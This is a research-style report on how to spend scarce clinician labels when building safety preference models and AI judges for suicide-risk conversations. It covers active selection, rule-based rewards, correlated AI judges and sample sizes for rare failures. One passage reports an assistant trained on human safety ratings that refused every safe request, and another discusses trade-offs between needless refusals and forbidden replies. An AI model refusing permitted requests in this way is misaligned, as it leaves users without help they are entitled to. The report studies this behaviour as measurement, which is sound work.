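Melikidze and colleagues found that picking the most uncertain comparison did not beat random selection for preference models and did worse for assistants. Picking comparisons with large gaps helped both, but it helped assistants far more. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for preference models and 0.008 for assistants as noise.

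The saving in labels follows the same pattern. Assistants trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons with large gaps beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the source of the claim that one-sixth of the annotations is enough. Preference models needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full dataset, a saving of only a third. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that preference models depend more on variety, which random selection already provides. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since always comparing the same two models produced the best assistant and by far the worst preference model.

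Choosing prompts can also help. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, used an existing preference model to score five replies to each prompt and kept the prompts on which its predicted preferences varied most. "Are you an AI assistant?" produces five similar replies, whereas a request for help with hacking may produce both refusals and instructions. An assistant trained on the top 10% of prompts from UltraFeedback won 37.0% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, compared with 36.5% at best for one trained on all the prompts. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues list it among the datasets labelled by AI judges. The method also needs a good preference model to start with, which a team with few expert labels lacks.

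In other experiments, active selection saved no labels. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between the assistants' own latest replies, including on a harmlessness task. Their active method chose the prompts with the most varied replies, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Models trained this way won no more often than those trained with random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. The model's average score on general ability tests barely changed with active selection, but fell by about 10 to 12 points with random selection because training collapsed in some runs.

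The extra computing time matters less when a psychiatrist supplies the labels, since an hour of her time costs far more than an hour of computing, but the lack of gain matters more. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, with AI labellers, but there is a plausible reason why their result differs from that of *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty models of different sizes produce replies of very different quality, which gives a selection rule more to choose from than one assistant's replies to the same prompt, which are much more alike. A clinical team should therefore expect selection to help most with finding rare situations, which seldom appear in a random sample, and less with choosing between two replies to a prompt it has already found.

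### Why selected examples make a biased test

Google tested its classifiers on part of the selected set, randomly held out from training. Because the selected set doesn't represent ordinary traffic, the scores may be higher or lower than they would be on that traffic.

Suppose 2% of conversations are borderline, and a classifier is right on 70% of those and 99.5% of the rest. Its accuracy is 98.9% on all conversations but only 70% on a test set of borderline cases.

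The opposite error, confidently calling a severe conversation safe, is more dangerous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are severe. In 50 of them the user is fairly open about it, and the classifier catches 40. In the other 50 the user only hints, and the classifier confidently calls every one safe. Because these 50 lie far from anything the classifier flags, the selection rule never sends them to experts. The test then shows the classifier catching 80% of severe cases, when it catches 40%. Training on the experts' labels can't correct the fault either, because those labels include none of the 50 conversations.

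Selection can also distort a comparison between two models. If a developer picks test items because model A's predictions on them were uncertain, the selection itself will lower A's score, and an equally good model with different weaknesses will appear better.

A developer can correct for selection by weighting the labels if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of reaching the experts. If the experts label half of the borderline conversations and one in 200 of the others, each label counts as 2 conversations in the first group and 200 in the second. But one missed severe case in the second group then also counts as 200, which makes the estimate unstable. Weighting doesn't work when a rule takes only the nearest or highest-ranked examples, as Google's does, because the rest have no chance of being selected.

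Adaptive selection can make even estimates of the preference model's uncertainty unreliable. The margins of error in Zhao and Jun's proof hold only if earlier answers did not influence which pairs the experts saw. Their guaranteed method therefore ends by collecting new labels for every selected pair and fitting the final model to those labels alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels the main stage requires.

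The simplest way to protect the test set is to draw it at random before selection begins, have experts label it, and never use it to choose examples or decide when to stop labeling. The developer will still have to search for severe cases separately, preferably through sources that don't depend on the model being tested, such as clinicians' referrals or users' complaints.

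## Replacing expert labels with written rules and AI judges

Careful selection reduces how many conversations experts read, but they still label each one individually. A psychiatrist who marks down fifty replies for scolding the user has given fifty labels to express one rule. She could instead write the rule once and have a language model apply it to every reply. Experts would then write rules and check a few hundred of the model's judgments.

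A model can also learn unintended rules from preference labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who favoured replies to people at risk of self-harm if they gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this usually means relabelling the data or collecting more.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

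Mu and colleagues' method goes as follows:

1. Write two policies, one defining which requests are unsafe and one describing the right reply to each kind. Someone who asks for a painless way to die should get a reply that acknowledges their feelings and declines. Someone who asks for a summary of a text about suicide should get the summary.
2. Split the policies into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request the assistant should refuse, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and any reply with forbidden content comes last.
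3. Prompt a language model, called the grader, to answer yes or no to each proposition, and record the probability it gives to "yes".
4. Check the grader against people. The researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 machine-written conversations and revised the prompts wherever the grader's answers differed from theirs.
5. Generate comparisons with a known order. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses to specification, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. Nobody has to rank them, because the developers chose the flaws.
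6. Fit a linear model that turns the grader's probabilities into a score, and add that score to the output of an ordinary preference model trained only on helpfulness:

total score = preference model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The φ are the grader's probabilities, together with five that summarise the response's overall class, such as "ideal". The fitting procedure chooses the weights w to minimise

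loss = max(0, 1 + score of worse response − score of better response)

which is zero once the better response leads by at least a point. During training, the assistant is rewarded with the total score.

This is the same weighted sum that Zhu and colleagues analysed, except that people chose the features. There are only 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of reply, so the square-root law predicts that fitting needs few comparisons. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts for each kind of reply were enough, and that fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

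The figure of 518 understates the human work. If the researchers judged every proposition that applied to each conversation, they gave about 7,600 yes-or-no answers. They also had to write the policies and prompts. The method depends on a strong grader. The largest model answered 93.6% of the propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for a model built with about 0.5% as much computing power.

### How the rules compared with human ratings

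For comparison, OpenAI also trained an assistant on human safety ratings. Annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7, which would come to about 27,000 ratings for the full set. Researchers then judged the finished assistants' replies without knowing which assistant had written them:

| Training data | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
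|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness labels and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns with equal weight. The rules had the highest F1 score, but it was only 1.3 points above the score with no safety data, and the standard errors on the two scores were 0.7 and 0.8. The human ratings produced the safest assistant and also the one that refused most often. If safe and unsafe requests are equally common, the human ratings are the better choice for developers who consider a forbidden reply more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, as many would for suicide risk.

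A separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations found a difference in the same direction. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.8% of replies from the assistant trained with rules and 1.2% from the one trained with human ratings.

An assistant trained on the human ratings might have done better with a different mix of examples. The first one refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked down. Mu and colleagues added such refusals by hand and trained again. The table shows the retrained version, which may still have some of the original problem. Developers who use rules avoid this problem because the grader penalises every needless refusal.

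Mu and colleagues also tested a smaller assistant with human ratings of only 518 responses. Its F1 score was 81.5, compared with 85.7 for the full set of ratings and 94.1 for rules. With only about 500 labels, then, using them to check a grader seems to work much better than training a preference model on them. Different people labelled the two sets, and the grader itself scored this test, which probably raised the rules' score somewhat.

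The evidence is weakest for self-harm. Mu and colleagues' test contained 283 requests the model should answer and 70 it should refuse outright, but none that called for the gentler refusal the policy prescribes for someone in distress. The style of the model's gentler refusals was poor at first, and improved when the researchers included more prompts calling for them in training.

### Rules chosen for each pair

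OpenAI's researchers wrote their own rules for four kinds of harm. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Most of these rules are irrelevant to any particular pair of responses, so a small model picks five for each pair, favouring rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses differ most. A larger language model then rates both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

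They used 1,000 pairs labelled this way to further train an existing preference model with 8 billion parameters. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest in the public ranking in January 2025. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9, and asking GPT-4 which response it preferred, without any rules, gave 93.4. The test has 740 comparisons, so the model got about nine more right when the rules were chosen than when all of them were applied.

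Most of the improvement was on requests that an assistant should refuse. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2% on harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

Li, Gao and colleagues also relabelled comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. The model started with a safety score of 92.7. Training on 5,000 comparisons raised the score to 93.7 with the machine's labels and lowered it to 91.2 with the original human labels. This difference may not mean that rules label better than people, because HH-RLHF's human labels are a poor match for RewardBench's safety test and the machine's labels may have suited the test better. The human labels also came from crowdworkers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the machine's labels would do better than clinicians' labels.

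Picking the rules on which two responses differ most also favours obvious differences. A missing AI disclaimer is easier to spot than a slightly better question about suicidal thoughts, even if the question matters more.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept human verdicts in *Skywork-Reward-V2* but used them mostly to guide machines. They gathered 40 million public comparisons from more than 40 sources, nearly all of which included prompts or responses written by language models.

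The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. People verified one set of labels, called gold, and language models produced another, called silver. In each round, the team trained a preference model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer, down to one when it was very confident. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The process resembles Google's selection of advertisements, except that language models label most of the selected examples.

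No people took part in the second stage. The team trained another preference model on gold labels alone and used it to filter the remaining public data. A pair could keep its original label if this model agreed with the label and either the language models or the best preference model from the first stage did too. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues say that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total nearer 100,000, or about 0.4% of the training set. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, which implies quick judgments. A psychiatrist's time would cost far more, so a clinical version would need a much smaller gold set.

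The resulting 8-billion-parameter preference model averaged 85.8 on seven public tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The new model scored 96.7 on the safety part of one of those tests, RewardBench 2, but an older Skywork model had already reached 96.9. The gains came mainly from other skills, such as following precise instructions.

An LMUnit model that checks each response against a written rubric had the highest overall score among the earlier models on RewardBench 2. It scored 82.1 overall and 91.3 on safety, while the new Skywork model scored 84.1 overall. Rubrics are therefore competitive as a general method, though in this comparison they were not the best way to judge safety.

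### Quality against volume

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs did not improve on the first model, which had been trained on a small, clean set. Many such public labels contradict each other, and adding more doesn't show which are right. By contrast, 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train a model that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

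Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method separately in the first round only. Filtering by language models without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, and adding human-labelled examples to the models' prompts raised it by another 0.9. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points.

How the annotators worked mattered even more:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
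|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a machine-written description of the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 3.2 points |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and models trained on those sets before the annotators labelled them had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. A person who only reads two responses and picks one may add little. For a clinical project, this is a reason to pay for fewer labels and give experts time to look up a drug interaction or a local crisis service.

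In another result, language models with human examples in the prompt matched 93% of the gold labels on objective questions, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. On subjective questions, the models matched 84% and people matched 76%. Some of the models' agreement probably reflects shared tools and habits rather than better labeling, because the gold labels came from people who had AI tools and the examples came from the same gold set.

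The pipeline is also least informative where experts disagree, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on. Many comparisons of crisis replies would be discarded under this rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences.

### Why thirty-two judges are not thirty-two people

If one AI judge is unreliable, a developer might try to average many, as one would with clinicians. Averaging works well only when the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of s, then m judges reduce the error variance as much as

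m / (1 + (m − 1)s)

independent ones. With s = 0.4, thirty-two judges are worth 2.4 independent judges, and no number of them is worth more than 2.5.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured the problem on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The researchers asked 32 models to label 1,000 items per task, measured how far the models' split of opinion was from the people's, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close.

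Suppose people split 60 to 40 on an item. One random person's vote has an expected squared error of 0.48, summed over both labels, and the average of m votes has an error of 0.48/m. If a panel's error is 0.12, it is worth four people. The results were:

| Task | People that 32 judges are worth | Estimated limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
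| Choosing the likelier explanation | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Toxic comments | 1.5 | not reported |

The toxicity figure comes from a different panel of 32 models and is the closest of the four to safety work.

These numbers partly reflect what the researchers measured. On an item that splits people 60 to 40, a panel that unanimously picks the majority label has an error of 0.32, so it is worth only 1.5 people. A developer who only needs the majority label may get more from the panel than the table suggests. But the judges' mistakes about the majority label also overlapped, and on the three language tasks Li, Yu and Li counted only about two independent votes among the 32.

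At most 11% of the judges' squared error on the language tasks came from a fixed bias, such as choosing "toxic" too often, which would be easy to subtract. The rest varied from item to item, and the judges tended to be wrong on the same items. These judges gave a single label with no explanation, so judges that reason before answering might do better. Results might also differ for clinical replies.

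Li, Yu and Li found that, in panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert ratings

A developer doesn't have to trust an AI judge to benefit from it. Suppose a judge rates 10,000 of an assistant's replies and calls 92% of them safe. Experts rate a random 400 of the same replies. They call 85% of those safe, where the judge calls 91% safe. The judge is 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 86%. In general,

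corrected average = judge's average on all replies + average of (expert rating − judge rating) on the checked replies

This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the checked replies are a random sample. Li, Yu and Li cite Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) for the formal version, called prediction-powered inference.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's rating and the expert's rating of the same reply. A weak judge can make the estimate noisier than the expert ratings alone, so it's better to multiply the judge's ratings by a weight, chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight and a very large number of judged replies, the experts need to supply only

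1 − ρ²

times as many ratings for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, 0.7 saves about half and 0.9 saves 81%. In the example, 400 expert ratings alone give a margin of error of 3.5 points, and a judge with a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it to 2.5.

The correction moves the AI judge's average score to what these particular experts would have given. If only three clinicians supply the 400 ratings and all are strict, the corrected score will be strict too. AI judges can reduce the number of items experts need to rate, but not the number of different experts needed (R).

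### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Such corrections save the fewest human labels when developers test a model at least as accurate as the judge, which is also when they most want the saving. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that the corrections can save at most half of the human labels in that case.

The reason is easiest to see for a preference model that picks the safer of two responses. The judge also picks one, and counts the preference model as wrong whenever the two differ. Suppose the preference model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 comparisons and the judge is wrong on a different 100. They differ on 200, and the judge is wrong in half of those cases, but only experts can tell which half. With these numbers, ρ² in the formula for the saving is 0.44.

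| Judge's errors per 1,000 | Errors shared with the preference model | Expert test labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 81% |
| 50 | 0 | 63% |
| 100 | 0 | 44% |
| 100 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% |

If a preference model has accuracy a, and the AI judge is no more accurate but is right more than half the time, the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a fraction 1 − 1/(2a). This fraction stays below one half even as a approaches 100%.

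Shared errors reduce the saving further. When the judge and the preference model make the same mistake, the judge counts the answer as correct. The 32 judges' tendency to fail together suggests that shared errors are likely if the judge and the preference model were built from similar pretrained models. Adding more judges of the same kind would not remove these errors.

A clinical team will often be in this position. It collects expert labels because general models don't judge crisis replies well enough, so a preference model trained on those labels should be more accurate than a general judge. If the judge were clearly more accurate, the team could use it to label the training data and would need fewer expert labels for training too.

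### Disagreement hidden in the wording

Critics can object that rules hide expert disagreement in their wording instead of resolving it. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on the policies, and they leave that process out of their work. Their 518 conversations test whether the grader understands a rule as the researchers do, not whether clinicians would accept it. If a rule required the AI disclaimer that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed about, a grader could apply it with perfect consistency, and the data would not show the disagreement.

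Someone also has to rank the combinations, deciding, for example, whether a warm reply without a disclaimer is better than a cold one with a disclaimer. The weights are fitted to this ranking, so these decisions affect every score.

The best reply is that people can at least read a written rule and dispute it. A psychiatrist who thinks the disclaimer rule is wrong can point to the sentence. She could hardly find the same preference in 27,000 ratings, where it would exist only as a pattern across many people's choices. The developer can also measure how much the dispute matters by scoring the same replies with and without the rule and counting how many comparisons change. If 1% change, the disagreement has little practical effect, but if 30% do, the developer has to decide whose standard to follow. Neither step needs new expert labels, and a revised rule applies immediately to all the data.

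This reply is strongest when people write and publish a short list of rules, as OpenAI did with its propositions and grading prompts. It is weaker when GPT-4 writes a hundred rules and another model chooses among them. It is weaker still for Skywork-Reward-V2, where language models wrote a separate guideline for each pair in the first stage. People rated a sample of 500 of those guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, but nobody could debate them all.

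Written rules also let a developer consult far more experts than could label the data. If a survey of 96 psychiatrists on AI disclaimers were extended to all 18 or so propositions in OpenAI's self-harm policy, it would take about 29 hours of their time in total, at a minute per answer.

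## How labelling budgets are set where errors are dangerous

Written rules and AI judges reduce the number of expert labels a project needs, but a developer still has to decide how many hours of expert time to buy and how to use them. The companies behind the largest chatbots have made this decision many times for health and safety. They often publish how many experts took part and how many responses the experts reviewed, but seldom explain how they chose those numbers. Medical imaging researchers faced the problem earlier and published more of their reasoning.

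### What AI developers have disclosed

The most detailed public data come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models handle health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians also graded model responses against 34 "consensus" criteria, which are only part of the benchmark's rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses these grades. Each case is one response paired with one criterion, and 186 physicians (R) gave 60,896 yes-or-no judgments on 29,511 cases (N), usually two per case (k). The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they answered "met" 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

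Differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician answers "met". The standard error from leniency would be 3.8 points for the average of three physicians and 1.5 points for the average of twenty. These physicians differed much less in strictness than the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies on 5-point scales, probably because the physicians answered yes-or-no questions. But the analysis has no term for physicians who are strict on some criteria and lenient on others. If a physician is strict about referrals and lenient about everything else, most of that effect is counted in the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains.

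The same analysis found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference (1.01 times). Adding the missing details to a test conversation could therefore reduce disagreement, and it costs less than adding raters. However, Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

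For suicide risk, the main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses: 677 on psychosis, mania and similar problems, 630 on suicide and self-harm, and 507 on emotional reliance on AI. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this reliability fair, which on Landis and Koch's scale would mean a kappa of 0.40 at most. More than 170 clinicians contributed, but some may only have written ideal responses or given advice, so the number of raters is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't report how many ratings each response received.

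Language models do much of the grading in OpenAI's larger tests. Alongside the clinicians' review, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes language-model graders for tests of mental health and emotional reliance. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports more than 4,000 evaluations of short safety notes about users' earlier conversations, but does not identify who or what did the scoring.

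The largest totals are for health in general. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". By June, the total was over 700,000, or about 2,700 per physician, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A separate panel compared physicians' responses with models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all.

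For biological risk, the experts mostly judge how much a model could help someone build a weapon. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) listed a trial measuring this for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without help from an AI model. According to Anthropic, biodefence experts then graded the plans with a detailed rubric. With 10 people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit.

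Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees but objects that the human evaluations behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

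These totals don't show how many expert labels went into training. OpenAI doesn't publish what share of its 700,000 reviews became training labels; 1% would be 7,000 labels and half would be 350,000. Much of the feedback became rubrics instead. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card mentions people who choose between responses and evaluate safety, but doesn't give the number of people or labels. Experts can also influence training without labelling anything. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a partnership in which suicide prevention specialists share guidance on how Anthropic's model should respond. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major papers on RLHF leave agreement figures out of their methods sections.

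### What medical imaging can teach

Diabetic retinopathy is a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and ophthalmologists grade its severity from photographs of the retina. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 of these photographs. Each photograph received 3 to 7 grades from a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior residents. The two test sets had only about 10,000 and 1,700 photographs, but at least seven ophthalmologists graded each one.

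The researchers also trained the network on smaller samples and found that its accuracy levelled off at about 60,000 photographs. Specialists had assigned at least 200,000 grades to the other 68,000 or so.

The figure of 60,000 is a poor guide for preference models, because the network Gulshan and colleagues used had previously learned only to recognise everyday objects, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about medicine and distress. Their division of labelling effort is a more useful guide. They used many images for training and collected more opinions per image for the test, where a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error.

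Jonathan Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) examined whether a majority vote was good enough for the test labels in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*. Three retina specialists graded images separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade. A majority vote of ophthalmologists caught only 83.8% of the cases that the specialists had graded as moderate or worse disease. A test set labelled by that vote would have missed about one in six of these cases, and a model that correctly detected them would have been marked wrong.

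Having specialists discuss each image was too slow for the training set of more than 1.6 million images. The researchers used grades settled by discussion for just 3,737 other images, to adjust the model's settings. With these grades and higher-resolution images, the chance that the model would rank a diseased eye above a healthy one rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. The study design doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the sharper images.

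Many of the disputes concerned a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that someone had overlooked, and a colleague could settle them by pointing it out. Disputes about a drug dose or a missed warning sign may be settled the same way. OpenAI used several stages of physician adjudication for a newer test, HealthBench Professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Discussion is less likely to help when psychiatrists disagree about how warm or directive a reply should be.

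Reserving discussion for the cases on which experts are likely to differ would be efficient. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work on diabetic retinopathy that predicted expert disagreement fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. AUC here is the chance of ranking a disputed case above an undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own best predictor for HealthBench reached only 0.58. A developer of a health chatbot therefore has to find contested cases by asking several people to rate a sample.

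### How regulators approach readers and cases

The value of computer-assisted detection software in radiology depends on the clinicians using it, so the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance recommends studies in which several clinicians read many cases with and without the software. The analysis should account for variation between clinicians as well as between cases, so that the result applies to clinicians and patients outside the study. The guidance sets no standard number of clinicians or cases and leaves manufacturers to justify their sample sizes.

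An invented example shows how such a calculation works. Suppose readers detect 5 percentage points more disease with the software on average, but the benefit has a standard deviation of 4 points between readers. Variation between cases adds a standard deviation of 30 points and everything else adds 40. The manufacturer wants an 80% chance of finding the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The same kind of variance formula that showed how many raters a safety score needs then gives:

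| Readers | Cases each reader must read | Total readings with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | – |
| 10 | 670 | 6,700 |
| 20 | 410 | 8,200 |

With five readers, the variation between them is too large for any number of patients to make up for. Using twenty readers instead of ten reduces the number of cases needed by 260 but adds 1,500 readings. A team would choose twenty if severe cases are hard to find, but might choose ten if it struggles to pay its clinicians.

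A developer can plan a comparison of two assistants in the same way, with the old assistant taking the place of reading without the software and the new one taking the place of reading with it. The estimates of variation have to come from a pilot, because a guess that is too low could leave the study with too few readers to detect a difference.

### How many cases a rare harm requires

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

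p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that an assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe conversations, a developer therefore needs 3,000 severe conversations without a failure.

This assumes that the experts recognise every failure. If they catch only 70%, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 0.7 in 1,000, and the test needs 3/0.0007, or about 4,300 cases. Any failures that the experts do find raise the requirement further:

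| Failures found | Cases needed if experts catch every failure | Cases needed if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 11,100 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. If a team plans for zero failures, finds one, and then adds cases to reach the next row, an unsafe system gets more than one chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

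Two experts per case would catch 91% of failures if each caught 70% and they missed failures independently. The test would then need only 3,300 cases, but 6,600 ratings. This is cheaper than rating 4,300 cases once each only if finding a case costs more than about 2.3 times as much as rating it. The second expert adds nothing for kinds of failure that both experts overlook.

If experts wrongly flag 2% of good replies, 4,300 cases will produce 86 false alarms, which someone has to separate from the real failures. When clinicians agree only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply is desirable, one clinician's answer per reply can't support a bound near 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Single answers to a narrower question, such as whether the reply describes a method of suicide, could support that bound.

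TechTarget quotes OpenAI as reporting that physicians tested 6,924 conversations before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. About 28 responses fell short. If the conversations were a random sample of use, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.55%, or 1 in 180, and higher still if the physicians missed some faults. The result is strong evidence about typical quality, but even a test this large can't show that failures are as rare as 1 in 1,000 when it finds 28 of them.

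Finding the cases can take more work than judging them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so collecting 3,000 such messages would require a random sample of 6 million. If an automated detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 4% of the flagged messages would be genuine, and staff would have to read 70,000 to find 3,000. At five minutes each, that is about 5,800 hours, so it makes sense for less specialised staff to do the first reading. The test would also leave out the 10% that the detector misses, which are probably the more veiled messages.

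The rule also applies to panels of experts, although 3/n is too rough for very small panels. If three experts all judge that a model gives no useful help with chemical weapons, up to 63% of comparable experts could still disagree, according to the exact formula. With nine unanimous experts, that upper limit falls to 28%.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team has $50,000 to build a preference model for suicide-risk conversations. It pays clinicians $100 an hour, and each clinician compares 12 pairs of replies an hour. The money buys 500 hours, or 6,000 labels at $8.33 each.

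The hourly rate is an assumption, and it may be low. The critique of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations estimates that research scientists who combine biology and machine learning earn the equivalent of about $150 to $250 an hour, but it gives no source. At $200 an hour, the team could afford only 3,000 labels. Its budget is small by industry standards, since Lambert treats about $500,000 as a smaller contract for preference data. But $8.33 per label is at least twelve times what each label cost the Skywork project, whose annotators were not clinicians.

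Every clinician also needs training before giving a usable label. At 90 minutes each, the length of the session that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists attended, one new rater costs as much as 18 labels. Thirty clinicians use up 9% of the budget before anyone compares a reply. With that included, a reasonable split would be:

| Purpose | Clinicians | Labels, or equivalent time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
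| Training sessions | 30 | 540 | $4,500 |
| Pilot to measure agreement | 10 | 600 | $5,000 |
| Final test | 20 others | 1,200 | $10,000 |
| Check on progress during labelling | The 10 from the pilot | 400 | $3,300 |
| Training data | The 10 from the pilot | 3,260 | $27,200 |

In the pilot, all ten clinicians compare the same 50 pairs, then judge 10 of them again two weeks later to show how often each clinician makes the same choice both times. If agreement varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 50 pairs are enough to estimate kappa to within about 0.1.

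The pilot's stopping rule depends on how many labels a second attempt would use. Rewriting the guidelines, retraining the ten clinicians and repeating the pilot would take 780 labels, leaving 2,480 for training instead of 3,260. If a noisy label is worth kappa clean ones, as the simple error model implies, then at a kappa of 0.3 the 3,260 labels are worth about 980 clean ones. The remaining 2,480 would be worth as much if the rewrite raised kappa to 0.40. If the first pilot gave a kappa of 0.5, the rewrite would have to raise it to 0.66, which is a lot to expect from one revision. The team could therefore go ahead at 0.5 or above and revise the guidelines if agreement is clearly lower.

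Each training pair gets one label, because new pairs show the model more situations. The team labels 1,600 pairs, trains one model on all of them and another on half, and compares the two on the 400 labels set aside for checking progress. If the model trained on all the pairs scores at least 3 points higher, about the smallest gain detectable with so few labels, the team labels another 800 similar pairs. Otherwise, it labels no more of them. Either way, it uses the remaining labels (860 or 1,660) on replies from an assistant trained against the first version of the preference model.

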